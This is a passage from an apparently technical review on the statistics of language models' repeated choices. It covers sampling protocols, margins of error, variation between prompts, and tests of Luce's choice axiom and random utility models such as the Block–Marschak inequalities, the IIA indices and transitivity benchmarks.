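Economists know this average as the mixed logit. According to *MixDPO* (2026), they introduced it to escape IIA and the assumption that everyone has the same preferences. They usually average over people, while here the average is over traces. Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train showed in 2000 that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model, a result that *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) cites. So if an unrestricted mixture of Luce rules fits a set of frequencies, the researcher learns little more than that a random utility model fits them. A restricted mixture is more informative, such as one that keeps Buchanan and Foster's portfolio formula and lets only the risk aversion β vary from trace to trace.

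*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) fitted mixtures of this kind to repeated pairwise choices by seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car. A mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single Luce rule did. The researchers inferred the components from the choices, not from traces, so the components need not correspond to kinds of reasoning. Because every menu was a pair, the data also can't show a violation of IIA.

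Chawla and colleagues reject "random utility models", a term that may mislead readers because they use it only for models with one fixed score per option plus independent noise. Their test does not rule out random utility in the wider sense, where rankings are drawn from any fixed distribution. If a third of traces rank the options ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. This distribution over three rankings produces a cycle that no single set of scores can produce.

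### When the average is still a random utility model

Averaging over traces gives a random utility model if the distribution of rankings underlying the traces is the same for every menu. The wording of the traces can still vary from menu to menu.

The example with two kinds of trace meets the condition even though IIA fails, because one distribution over rankings accounts for both menus. Adding Gumbel noise to the logarithms of a trace's weights gives a random ranking, and averaging over the two kinds of trace gives the overall distribution. ABC and CBA each get 20.6 percent, ACB and CAB each get 24.4 percent, and BAC and BCA each get 5 percent. The rankings with A first add up to 45 percent, which is A's share of the full menu. Those with A above B add up to 69.4 percent, which is A's share when the menu is just A and B.

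A real prompt may not meet the condition, because it lists the options before the model starts to reason. The menu is part of x in the formula for P(a | x), so every token of the trace depends on it, and adding C can change how often each kind of trace occurs. Suppose that, with C on the list, the traces with weights 8, 1 and 1 make up 90 percent of all traces instead of half. A's share of the full menu is then 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10 = 73 percent, up from 69.4 percent without C. This increase violates regularity, so no random utility model fits, although each trace still follows Luce's rule with fixed weights.

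In Foster's game, the order in which the actions were listed strongly affected the answers models gave after reasoning. When the prizes gave the player no reason to favour either action, Gemma 4 31B chose the one listed first in all 1,440 replies, and the other two open-weight models did so more than 99 percent of the time. Swapping the order reversed nearly every choice. Each action's pooled share was one half only because Foster presented both orders equally often. Randomising the order fixes this problem, but it can't undo the effect of an extra option on the traces.

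An extra option can also affect choices by changing the answer scores. Buchanan and Foster found their IIA violations in single-letter answers, which involved no trace. Economists model this kind of effect too. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) describes a context-dependent model in which each option on the menu raises or lowers the utility of every other. A researcher who has only counts of final answers can't distinguish such shifts from a change in the mix of traces.

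With an open-weight model, a researcher can keep the distribution of traces the same by leaving C in the prompt, letting the model reason about all three apartments, and forbidding the letter C only at the final draw. The scores of A and B after each trace also stay the same, so the result is exactly a random utility model. In the example, A's share is then 69.4 percent. Discarding the runs that ended in C and rescaling the rest gives A 81.8 percent instead, because it also discards most of the traces that favour C. For one-letter answers without reasoning, the two procedures give the same number.

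## How should the samples be collected, and how many are enough?

A hundred answers estimate a choice probability only if they all come from the same distribution, and you can't tell from the counts alone whether they do. Suppose a model picks apartment A with 80 percent probability for the first fifty answers, then the provider updates the model and the probability falls to 44 percent for the other fifty. The expected count for A is 62 out of 100, but neither version picks A 62 percent of the time. Most of the steps below guard against hidden mixtures like this.

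### A protocol for collecting answers

1. Fix the model version and all settings, and save them with every answer. The settings include temperature, top-p, the amount of reasoning and the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the question). Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, sets out a protocol for asking models repeatedly which brands they recommend, and describes what happens without such records. The files of one older data set don't state the temperature, one manuscript gives 0.3 and another 0.7, and the records can't settle which is right. For one-letter answers, odds of 2 to 1 at temperature 0.7 would be 5 to 1 at 0.3.

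2. Start a new conversation for each draw, with no history and no memory feature. Otherwise the model reads its earlier answers, and they can influence the next one.

3. Cross the order of the options with their letters. If the first apartment on the list always has the letter A, moving it to second place also changes its letter, and the researcher can't tell a bias towards first place from a bias towards A. Three apartments have six possible orders and six ways to receive the letters, which makes 36 arrangements. Nine well-chosen ones are enough for every apartment to appear once in each combination of place and letter, so 108 draws give 12 per arrangement. The counts for each arrangement should stay separate, because balancing also gives equal shares to a model that always picks the first option.

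4. Save the full text of every reply and report the invalid ones. If 10 of 100 replies name no apartment and A gets 56 of the other 90, A has 62 percent of the valid answers. Its share could have been anywhere from 56 to 66 percent if the model had chosen every time. Asking again until a valid answer arrives hides this uncertainty. The saved text also allows a recount. In one of Żatuchin's data sets, the first counting program matched brand names inside longer words and found the accounting firm EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers. The corrected program found it in 437.

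5. Send the requests for all menus and arrangements in random order. If the researcher collects the three-apartment menu on Monday and the pairs on Friday, an update on Wednesday will look like a violation of IIA.

6. Repeat one baseline menu from the first day to the last, and compare its early answers with its late ones. One simple test shuffles the labels "early" and "late" many times and checks how often the shuffled data show a gap as large as the real one.

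The baseline needs many draws of its own. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in A's share from 62 to 50 percent, you need about 265 early and 265 late answers. A smaller baseline can reveal a large change, but finding no change in it is only weak evidence that the share stayed the same.

### Why fresh contexts give nearly independent draws

The usual formulas for sampling error assume that the draws are independent and identically distributed (iid), meaning that one answer doesn't affect the chance of another and the probabilities stay the same from draw to draw.

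When each sample is drawn in a fresh context, the network starts from the same weights and text, and only the random numbers differ. If the model reasons before answering, it writes a new trace for each draw, so the answers remain independent of one another even when the traces differ greatly. People carry memories, moods and second thoughts from one question to the next, and psychologists disagree about how much this matters.

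In an experiment by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 18 people each made 800 choices between gambles, with each of the main pairs shown 20 times. The researchers treated the 20 answers to a pair as iid. Birnbaum (2012) argued in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples* that some participants had changed their preferences during the experiment.

Birnbaum compared every repetition of a set of ten pairs with every other repetition and counted how many of the ten choices differed. If someone switches from one set of preferences to another, repetitions from the same period should agree closely and those from different periods should not, so the counts should vary a lot. Birnbaum measured that variance, then shuffled the answers to each pair across repetitions 100,000 times to see how much variance iid answers would produce. Birnbaum also tested whether repetitions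 further apart in time differed more. Eight of the 18 participants failed at least one of the two tests.

In a made-up example of Birnbaum's, someone answers two yes-or-no questions 20 times and says yes to each 10 times. If the answers were independent, they would match in about 10 of the 20 repetitions, but they match in 16. An analyst who keeps only the share of yes answers to each question can't detect this dependence, because both shares are one half either way.

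In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), including Regenwetter, used another test, which counts how often a participant switches between consecutive answers to the same pair. It rejected iid in about 3 percent of 540 cases, no more than expected by chance. They also found that the false-alarm rate of Birnbaum's tests depends on the choice probabilities, and that the tests' results did not replicate for the same participants on the other two thirds of the data. These findings weaken Birnbaum's case considerably, but they don't establish that the answers were iid, because a test on 20 answers to a single pair can easily miss a gradual change.

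To make people forget their earlier answers, the researchers mixed in 200 distractor questions and kept at least 24 trials between appearances of the same pair. With a language model, starting a new conversation is enough to remove all memory of earlier answers.

### What can still go wrong

Fresh contexts remove the model's memory of earlier answers, but conditions on the server can still affect new ones. Computers round numbers when they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the logits, and that order can depend on which other requests the server is processing. Answers can therefore differ even at temperature 0. Żatuchin reanalysed another group's tests of five models on eight tasks, with ten runs per prompt at temperature 0, and found that accuracy varied between runs for every model on every task. At temperature 1, this rounding noise is probably small compared with the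 randomness of sampling. But it could make answers to requests sent at the same moment slightly more alike, which is another reason to spread the requests for each menu over time.

Updates are more serious because they can shift all later answers in the same direction. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists new versions behind the name "chat-latest" on August 6, October 7 and November 24, so a researcher who used that name all autumn would have pooled at least three models. Models with fixed names can change too. On September 25, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images, kept both names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Żatuchin points out that providers can also change a model's numerical precision, safety filters or routing without announcing a new version.

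There is some evidence of drift in real data. Żatuchin compared the early and late halves of 100 rounds in which other researchers gave ChatGPT a political questionnaire under five personas. The distribution of answers differed noticeably between the halves in 16 percent of the combinations of question and persona, and in none of the combinations with politically neutral questions.

Researchers also create a mixture when they pool answers to several wordings of a question. If A gets 90 percent under one wording and 34 percent under another, its pooled share is 62 percent when the wordings are weighted equally. If the program picks a wording at random for each draw, the answers are still iid, but they describe the average over wordings. That average might not follow Luce's rule even if every wording does, for the same reason that an average over traces might not.

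### How many draws of one prompt?

For n independent draws and a true share p, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin is widest at a share of one half, and halving the margin takes four times as many draws. The formula fails at the extremes, because an option with no picks would get a margin of zero. For that case, we can find the highest true rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of no picks. With 100 draws, solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3 percent. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of draws.

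| Draws | Margin near one half | Highest plausible rate after zero picks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | 26% |
| 20 | ±22 points | 14% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 3% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 0.7% |

Rare options are a particular problem for the Luce model because it works with odds. The standard error of the log-odds between two options is roughly the square root of 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are their counts. With 62 picks of A and 8 of C, the odds are 7.75 to 1, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 3.7 to 16. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of picks of C.

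Comparing menus takes more draws than describing one. In the earlier example of removing C, the researcher needs about 1,900 draws of each menu for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true share of 63 percent for A from the 67 percent that the Luce model predicts. If A's true share is 50 percent, which would also violate regularity, about 265 draws of each menu are enough to detect the fall from 62 percent. A study with 100 draws per menu can therefore find large violations of random utility but will usually miss modest violations of IIA. Sampling noise makes the odds differ somewhat between menus even when IIA holds exactly, so any measure of violations has to subtract that noise.

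Żatuchin's simulations give similar results for counts of recommended brands. With five runs in each of two conditions, a standard test detected a large difference only 15 to 19 percent of the time. Reaching 80 percent took 15 to 25 runs per condition. "Large" here means a Cliff's delta of 0.474, where Cliff's delta is the probability that a random value from one group exceeds a random value from the other, minus the probability of the reverse. For a choice between two apartments, it equals the difference between the shares of runs that choose a given apartment in each condition, so a large difference would be, for example, 74 percent in one condition and 26 percent in the other.

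### Why more draws don't replace more prompts

All these margins describe one exact prompt. Usually the researcher wants to know how the model chooses between apartments when someone asks in any reasonable way, and more draws of one wording don't help with that. The error in the average share over m wordings, with n draws each, has the variance

σ²_wording/m + σ²_draw/(mn).

The first term comes from differences between wordings and the second from sampling. Only more wordings reduce the first term. Suppose A's share averages 50 percent and has a standard deviation of 15 points across wordings. These are the margins for the average over all reasonable wordings:

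| Design | Total draws | Margin if wording is ignored | Correct margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1,000 draws | 1,000 | ±3 points | ±30 points |
| 20 wordings, 50 draws each | 1,000 | ±3 points | ±7 points |
| 20 wordings, 500 draws each | 10,000 | ±1 point | ±7 points |
| 1,000 wordings, 1 draw each | 1,000 | ±3 points | ±3 points |

Increasing the draws per wording from 50 to 500 reduces the correct margin of error only from 7.2 to 6.6 points. Ignoring the variation between wordings makes the larger study look seven times as precise as it is.

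To get the correct margin, the researcher must cluster the errors by prompt. The simplest way is to compute A's share for each prompt and treat those shares as the observations, so that 20 prompts count as 20 data points however many draws each has. The researcher can also resample prompts with replacement, keeping each prompt's draws together, and measure how much the average varies across resamples. Neither method works with a single prompt, because the variation between prompts can't be estimated from one.

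Measurements of how much prompts matter are still scarce for choices, but there is a large one for creative tasks. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, had 12 models list uses for a plastic bottle under 10 prompts, 100 times each, for a total of 12,000 samples. A scoring program rated the originality of the ideas, and the researchers also counted how many ideas each answer contained. They then split the variance into parts:

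| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between models | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Differences between prompts | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.07% | about 11% |
| Repeated answers by one model to one prompt | 10.56% | 33.70% |

Someone who asks each model once could therefore mistake a fair amount of noise for a difference between models, especially in the number of ideas. These figures don't carry over to apartment choices, because an originality score averages over all the ideas in an answer, typically nearly 50, which removes much of the randomness. A single choice of A or B has nothing to average, so sampling noise should make up a larger part of its variance.

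The prompt share also depends on which prompts the researchers picked. Telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet raised originality considerably, but rewording the basic question, reordering it or adding spelling mistakes made little difference. If the researchers had used ten paraphrases of the basic question instead, the prompt share would presumably have been much smaller.

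Haase and colleagues recommend at least 50 samples for measuring the spread of answers and the chance of exceptional ones. Fifty is not many for measuring the chance of exceptional answers, because an answer with a 1 percent probability won't appear in 50 draws about 60 percent of the time.

### Letting a pilot set the number

Żatuchin first recommended fixed numbers of runs, such as 5 to 7 for exploratory work and 15 to 20 for rigorous work. The second version of the paper, from September 2026, withdraws them because the calculations behind them had used synthetic data by mistake. The new rule is to run a pilot of about ten draws per prompt and calculate the rest from its variances:

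G = σ²_cell / (σ²_cell + σ²_residual/n).

A cell is one combination of model and prompt. The cell variance measures how much the true averages of the cells differ, and the residual variance measures how much repeated answers within a cell differ. G is the part of the variance in the measured averages that reflects real differences between cells. Setting it to 0.80 and solving for n gives

n = 4 · σ²_residual / σ²_cell.

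For 250 different questions about brands, the variances were 0.414 between cells and 0.080 within them, so a single run was enough. For five versions of one question about gifts, the variance between versions was only 0.006, and the rule gave 56 runs. The uncertainty range for that estimate started at 19 runs and had no upper limit, so the pilot didn't settle how many runs are needed. The five versions may hardly differ, in which case no number of runs will rank them reliably.

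The rule gives only the number of draws needed to tell the prompts apart. In the example with a standard deviation of 15 points across wordings, it gives about 40 draws per wording. One draw from each of many wordings is better for estimating the average over wordings, and the calculation with 1,900 draws applies to a comparison of two menus. A researcher has to decide which of these to measure before choosing the number of draws.

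The method seems to work outside its own field. Żatuchin estimated variances from the first ten runs of three data sets by other groups and used them to predict how reliable averages of repeated runs would be. The prediction held in 37 of 39 cases and partly held in the other two. None of the three data sets involves brands or consumer choices. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which sells a product that uses the protocol.

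### Reading probabilities instead of counting

If the model answers with one letter and the interface returns token probabilities, a single request can replace thousands of draws. A researcher who counts answers needs about 3,000 draws without a single C to show that the model picks C less than 0.1 percent of the time. The token probability shows this directly, if the interface returns enough of the likely tokens to include C. The researcher still has to vary the order, letters and wording, because position bias affects token probabilities as much as it affects counts.

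Reading probabilities helps much less when the model writes a reasoning trace before answering. In the earlier example where differences between traces accounted for 92 percent of the variance, reading the letter's probability after each of 92 traces is about as precise as counting the answers from 100 traces.

Some of the strongest commercial models no longer let developers set temperature or top-p. OpenAI's changelog for the September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra states that the model accepts no custom value for either setting and returns no token probabilities. For other GPT-6 models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and token-probability settings from a request unless they have switched reasoning off, which only some of the models allow. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Release notes*, 2026). Reasoning is always on in that model, and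 Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. Anthropic's *Migration guide* explains that Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any non-default value of these three settings, but except at the two highest effort levels, it can answer without reasoning first.

| Model | Custom temperature | Can answer without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Yes |
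| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | Yes, except at the two highest effort levels |

Token probabilities from the OpenAI models follow the same rule as temperature. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which came out on November 17, doesn't mention sampling settings, so a researcher should send a test request before planning a study around them.

Researchers can still count answers from a model without these controls, but the counts describe the model at the temperature the provider has chosen. They yield ratios such as willingness to pay, but not the scale κ. Comparing several temperatures requires an open-weight model or one of the smaller commercial ones. Sorting the answers by reasoning trace is also difficult, since Claude Opus 5 omits its reasoning text by default and returns only a summary on request.

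## Do the frequencies pass the tests of Luce's model and random utility?

The frequencies mostly fail these tests. When researchers add an option to a menu, the odds between the original options usually change, which violates Luce's model. Random utility allows such changes within limits, but both language models in the largest direct test of random utility exceeded those limits. Choices between pairs of options look much better, because language models usually rank options consistently from one pair to the next, even though the strength of their preferences depends on the menu.

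### From the strictest test to the weakest

Suppose a researcher has offered the three apartments on all four possible menus, with so many draws that we can ignore sampling error. These are the shares in percent:

| Menu | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 62 | 30 | 8 |
| A and B | 65 | 35 | – |
| A and C | 80 | – | 20 |
| B and C | – | 75 | 25 |

IIA requires the odds between two apartments to be the same on every menu that contains both. The odds of A over C are 7.75 to 1 when B is available and 4 to 1 when it isn't, so IIA fails and no set of Luce weights fits the table.

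Random utility is less demanding. Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that every random utility model satisfies a certain family of inequalities, and Falmagne proved in 1978 that any complete table of choice probabilities that satisfies them comes from such a model. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, state the Block–Marschak inequality for an option x and a menu D as

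Σ (−1)^(|E| − |D|) · P(x, E) ≥ 0.

P(x, E) is the probability of choosing x from menu E. The sum runs over every menu E that contains D, including D itself, with a minus sign when E has an odd number of options outside D. Under random utility, this sum is the probability of drawing a ranking that puts x above everything else in D and below everything outside D. A probability can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

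For apartment A and the menu of A and B, the sum is 65 − 62 = 3 percent, the probability of the ranking CAB. For A and the menu of A alone, it is 100 − 65 − 80 + 62 = 17 percent, the probability that A comes last. The remaining sums are also positive, and all the sums together give the full distribution of rankings: ABC 45 percent, ACB 17, BAC 18, BCA 12, CAB 3 and CBA 5. So a random utility model fits this table perfectly, although Luce's model doesn't.

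Regularity only compares an option's share before and after the menu grows. In the table, adding a third apartment lowers every share. If A's share against B alone had been only 58 percent, adding C would have raised it to 62 percent, and a random utility model would have had to give the ranking CAB a probability of −4 percent.

With three options, a researcher needs to check only regularity, because the other inequalities follow from it. The 17 percent above, for example, is the drop in B's share when C is added to A and B (35 − 30) plus the drop in C's share when B is added to A and C (20 − 8).

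With four options, a table can satisfy regularity and still violate random utility. Suppose A gets 50 percent against B, 45 percent if C is added, 45 percent if D is added instead, and 20 percent if both are added. A's share falls with each addition, as regularity requires. Under random utility, the drop from 50 to 45 means that A ranks above B but below C in only 5 percent of the rankings drawn, and likewise for D. Adding both can therefore lower A's share by at most 10 points, but here it falls by 30. The Block–Marschak sum, which random utility requires to be nonnegative, is 50 − 45 − 45 + 20 = −20 percent.

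### What sampling error does to the verdict

A table of sampled choices can fail any of these tests by chance. If the shares above came from 100 draws per menu, the change in the odds of A over C would be about 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence against IIA. With 400 draws per menu, it would be 2.9 standard errors.

Raw counts can violate the inequalities even when the model holds. If a chooser follows Luce's formula exactly, with weights of 62, 30 and 8 for A, B and C, A's true share falls from 67 to 62 percent when C joins the menu. With 20 draws from each menu, A's count will still rise about three times in ten. A researcher who treats every such rise as a failure will reject many choosers that satisfy the model, and will reject them more often as the number of menus grows.

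A better test measures the distance between the observed shares and the nearest shares that a random utility model could produce. The researcher then uses the bootstrap, resampling the answers many times to see how large a distance chance alone would create. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018), an experiment with people, used 500 resamples for each test and found that regularity failed in the pooled data.

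### Direct tests of random utility

Chang and colleagues applied this method to GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They told each model to choose one Apple Watch from a list, as if buying it for itself, and to reply with only the watch's number. They used 18 watches and tested every menu of two or three, plus a 3 percent sample of the larger menus, for 8,807 menus in all. They asked each model about each menu 2,000 times, shuffling the order of the watches each time, which produced about 17.6 million answers per model.

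Eighteen watches have about 6.4 quadrillion possible rankings, so a computer can't check them one by one. Chang and colleagues wrote an algorithm that works with the Block–Marschak inequalities instead. Because the inequalities involve the shares for every menu, the algorithm searches over possible shares for the menus that nobody offered. With 10,000 resamples, the test took about two minutes per model, while existing methods had not finished after 24 hours.

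Random utility failed for both models, with p-values that round to zero. With so many answers, even a slight misfit would be statistically significant, so the distance is more informative. It was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Spread evenly, these distances correspond to moving about 10 percentage points from one watch to another on every menu for GPT-6 Luna and about 5 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is enough to matter for predicting market shares.

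The smaller distance doesn't necessarily make DeepSeek V4 Flash the more coherent chooser, because a program that picks watches completely at random satisfies Luce's model exactly and has a distance of zero. DeepSeek V4 Flash also has the wider confidence interval, which suggests that its answers were more scattered.

An earlier benchmark gives a more mixed picture, on a smaller scale. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation of a software package for analysing choices, describes tests of GPT-4o-mini on office decisions such as where to send a support ticket or what to do with a job application. Each case had five possible actions, and the researchers offered all ten pairs and five menus of three. They drew 20 answers per menu at temperature 0.7 and repeated everything under five system prompts. This is the percentage of cases whose frequencies passed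 the random utility test:

| Scenario | Minimal | Decision tree | Conservative | Aggressive | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | 50 | 30 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| System alerts | 70 | 60 | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Content moderation | 50 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| Job applications | 70 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Procurement (incomplete) | 67 | 88 | 50 | 38 | 63 |

The minimal prompt was a bare instruction, and the decision-tree prompt gave explicit if-then rules. The conservative prompt favoured escalating a case, the aggressive one favoured automation, and the last asked for numbered reasoning. Each complete scenario had ten cases, so one case changes a pass rate by ten percentage points. Over the four complete scenarios, 19 of 40 cases passed under the decision-tree prompt and 28 of 40 under each of the conservative and aggressive prompts. I wouldn't conclude from this that if-then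 rules make a model less coherent, especially since the decision-tree prompt did best in procurement.

PrefGraph also tested one answer per menu at temperature 0, where 74 to 92 percent of cases, depending on the scenario, fitted a single ranking. The documentation attributes the lower pass rates at temperature 0.7 to inconsistencies that single answers miss. Sampling error could explain part of the drop, since the documentation mentions no correction for it. If the model picks an action 19 times out of 20 from a pair and all 20 times after a third action is added, that one extra answer makes the raw shares violate regularity.

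Noise can't explain everything, though. Only 8 to 12 percent of menus produced mixed answers, and some reversals were complete. In one temperature-0 example, GPT-4o-mini chose to arrange a phone interview with an applicant rather than put the applicant on hold. When the menu also included automatic rejection, it chose to put the applicant on hold. Adding the harshest action made the middle one more attractive, a compromise effect that random utility rules out.

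### How far does one extra option move the odds?

Buchanan and Foster measured the size of IIA violations in their twelve models, all answering without reasoning. They took pairs of portfolios and added a third with a lower expected return and a higher risk than either. For each pair they computed D, the change in the log-odds between the original two portfolios, and converted it into an index:

I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)).

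If the odds stay the same, D is zero and the index is 1. If the odds change by a factor of k in either direction, the index is 2/(1 + k). For example, a change from 3:1 to 6:1 gives 0.67, and so does a change from 3:1 to 1.5:1. The researchers averaged the index over all the pairs they tested.

They computed five other indices from the same kind of question, including the completeness index described earlier. Reflexivity uses two identical portfolios and is 1 if both letters are equally likely. Monotonicity measures whether a portfolio with more return and less risk gets the higher probability. Transitivity measures whether rankings from separate pairs agree. Continuity measures whether the preference passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually changes into another.

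Monotonicity and continuity were perfect for all twelve models. The table shows three of the other indices, along with the scale κ, which converts utility into logit units, and the risk aversion β:

| Model | Transitivity | Reflexivity | IIA | κ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
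| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |
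| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |

An index of 0.122 corresponds to odds that change by a factor of about 15, and an index of 0.920 to a factor of about 1.2. These factors are rough because each index is an average over many pairs.

Buchanan and Foster link the violations to position bias, because Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 14B do badly on both reflexivity and IIA. The table supports this only weakly. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has a reflexivity of zero and one of the better IIA scores, while Gemma 2 9B has the reverse combination. The two indices correlate at about 0.24 across the twelve models. The researchers also corrected the odds for position before computing the IIA index, so a constant bonus for the first option can't be lowering it.

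A larger κ also lowers the index, because the same change in utility then moves the log-odds further. Dividing the typical change in log-odds by κ gives a change in utility of about 1.8 for Gemma 4 31B and about 4 for Llama 3.1 8B, where one unit of utility is equivalent to one percentage point of expected return. Llama 3.1 8B therefore appears to have less stable utilities than Gemma 4 31B, even though it has the best IIA index. Its index is high because its κ is small, so its choices respond only weakly to differences in utility.

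Buchanan and Foster found further evidence for this by training three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same risk attitude with different values of κ. The IIA index was 0.95 at κ = 1, 0.86 at κ = 2 and 0.50 at κ = 4. The change in utility also rose, from about 0.10 to 0.28, so scale isn't the whole explanation.

Sampling error also lowers the index for the closed models whose choices the researchers had to count, because any chance difference in the odds counts as a violation, whichever direction it goes. If the true odds were 3 to 1 on both menus, 50 draws from each would give an index of about 0.8 on average. The open-weight models' scores don't have this problem because they come directly from the logits.

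### A preregistered test with a noise correction

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, researchers at AltSlate Labs dealt with noise explicitly. They preregistered five hypotheses and made 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial decision model. Like the services described earlier, Jev returns a probability for each option instead of text to be sampled and counted. Identical calls often return slightly different probabilities, so the noise comes from the service itself rather than from sampling an answer.

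The tasks also differed from the apartment and portfolio choices because they had correct answers. Jev classified customer requests by intent and news stories by topic. For each text, the researchers added a third label to see how it changed the log-odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong label. They measured this change on the 647 texts where both original labels had a real chance of being chosen.

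To separate real changes from noise, they ran every option list twice. Call the change in log-odds ΔL, the difference between the two runs of the longer list n₃, and the difference between the two runs of the shorter list n₂. The corrected squared change is

y = ΔL² − (n₃² + n₂²)/2.

ΔL contains the noise from one run of each list, while the difference between two runs of the same list contains that list's noise twice, so the formula halves the squares of the repeat differences. If ΔL is 0.4 and both repeat differences are 0.2, then y is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12, and the systematic change is its square root, about 0.35. Because y can be negative for a single text, the researchers averaged it over texts before taking the root.

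In the two sets of customer requests, adding one label changed the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.52, depending on the kind of label. This multiplies or divides the odds by 1.2 to 1.7. Even a label from an unrelated field, which received at most 0.1 percent of the probability, changed the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23. Longer lists had larger effects. With 255 labels, most of them irrelevant, the change reached about 1.0, or a factor of 2.8 in the odds.

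The researchers also added a paraphrase of the wrong label, a version of the identical-apartment problem, in which Luce's model takes probability from every original option. Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects is a theory in which people discard options that lack some desired feature. A paraphrase has the same features as the original, so under this theory it takes its share only from the original, and the two split it equally. These are the average probabilities in percent:

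| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | 65.6 | 34.4 | – |
| Luce's prediction | 49 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Elimination by aspects | 65.6 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Jev | 64.0 | 23.6 | 12.4 |

Jev's probability for the correct label was close to what elimination by aspects predicts, but the paraphrase got only about a third of the probability that the two wrong labels shared. The result fitted neither theory under the rules the researchers had set in advance.

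They ran two other models for comparison. Kev-4B scores each option separately and rescales the scores to sum to 1, so Luce's model should describe it almost exactly. Adding one option changed its log-odds by only 0.01 to 0.03. The other model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, is an ordinary language model and was given all the labels in the prompt. Its log-odds changed by 0.70 to 1.10, more than Jev's. The contrast suggests that IIA fails because the model reads all the options together, although the three models also differ in other ways.

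This study is evidence against Luce's model but not against random utility. The table above shows no violation of regularity, since both original labels lost probability when the paraphrase was added. The researchers list a proper regularity test as future work.

### Why choices between pairs look more coherent

Since pairs alone can't test IIA or regularity, what remains is whether the pairs agree with one another. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested two forms of agreement. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The second condition is random utility restricted to pairs. For up to five options, it holds exactly when every three options satisfy

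P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Neither condition implies the other. In the earlier example with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB at one third each, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so random utility holds even though the majority choices form a cycle.

Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of gambles from experiments with people. Each set had five gambles, in which a higher prize came with a lower chance of winning. The models answered with a single token. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, with six ways of writing the amounts and probabilities and ten random seeds. This produced 60,000 choices, or 20 from each model for each pair in each format.

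The researchers then computed 600 Bayes factors, which compare how well a restricted and an unrestricted model explain the data. Only 11 gave substantial evidence against one of the two conditions, ten of them against random utility. All 11 came from versions that Meta had trained to chat or follow instructions, and seven of those came from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

This result looks good, since only about 5 percent of all possible sets of pairwise probabilities for five options satisfy the random utility condition. However, a model that always picks the first gamble listed would also pass both tests, because pooling the two orders gives each gamble a share of one half in every pair. Song and colleagues also reused the same ten seeds for every question, so the answers to different pairs were probably not independent.

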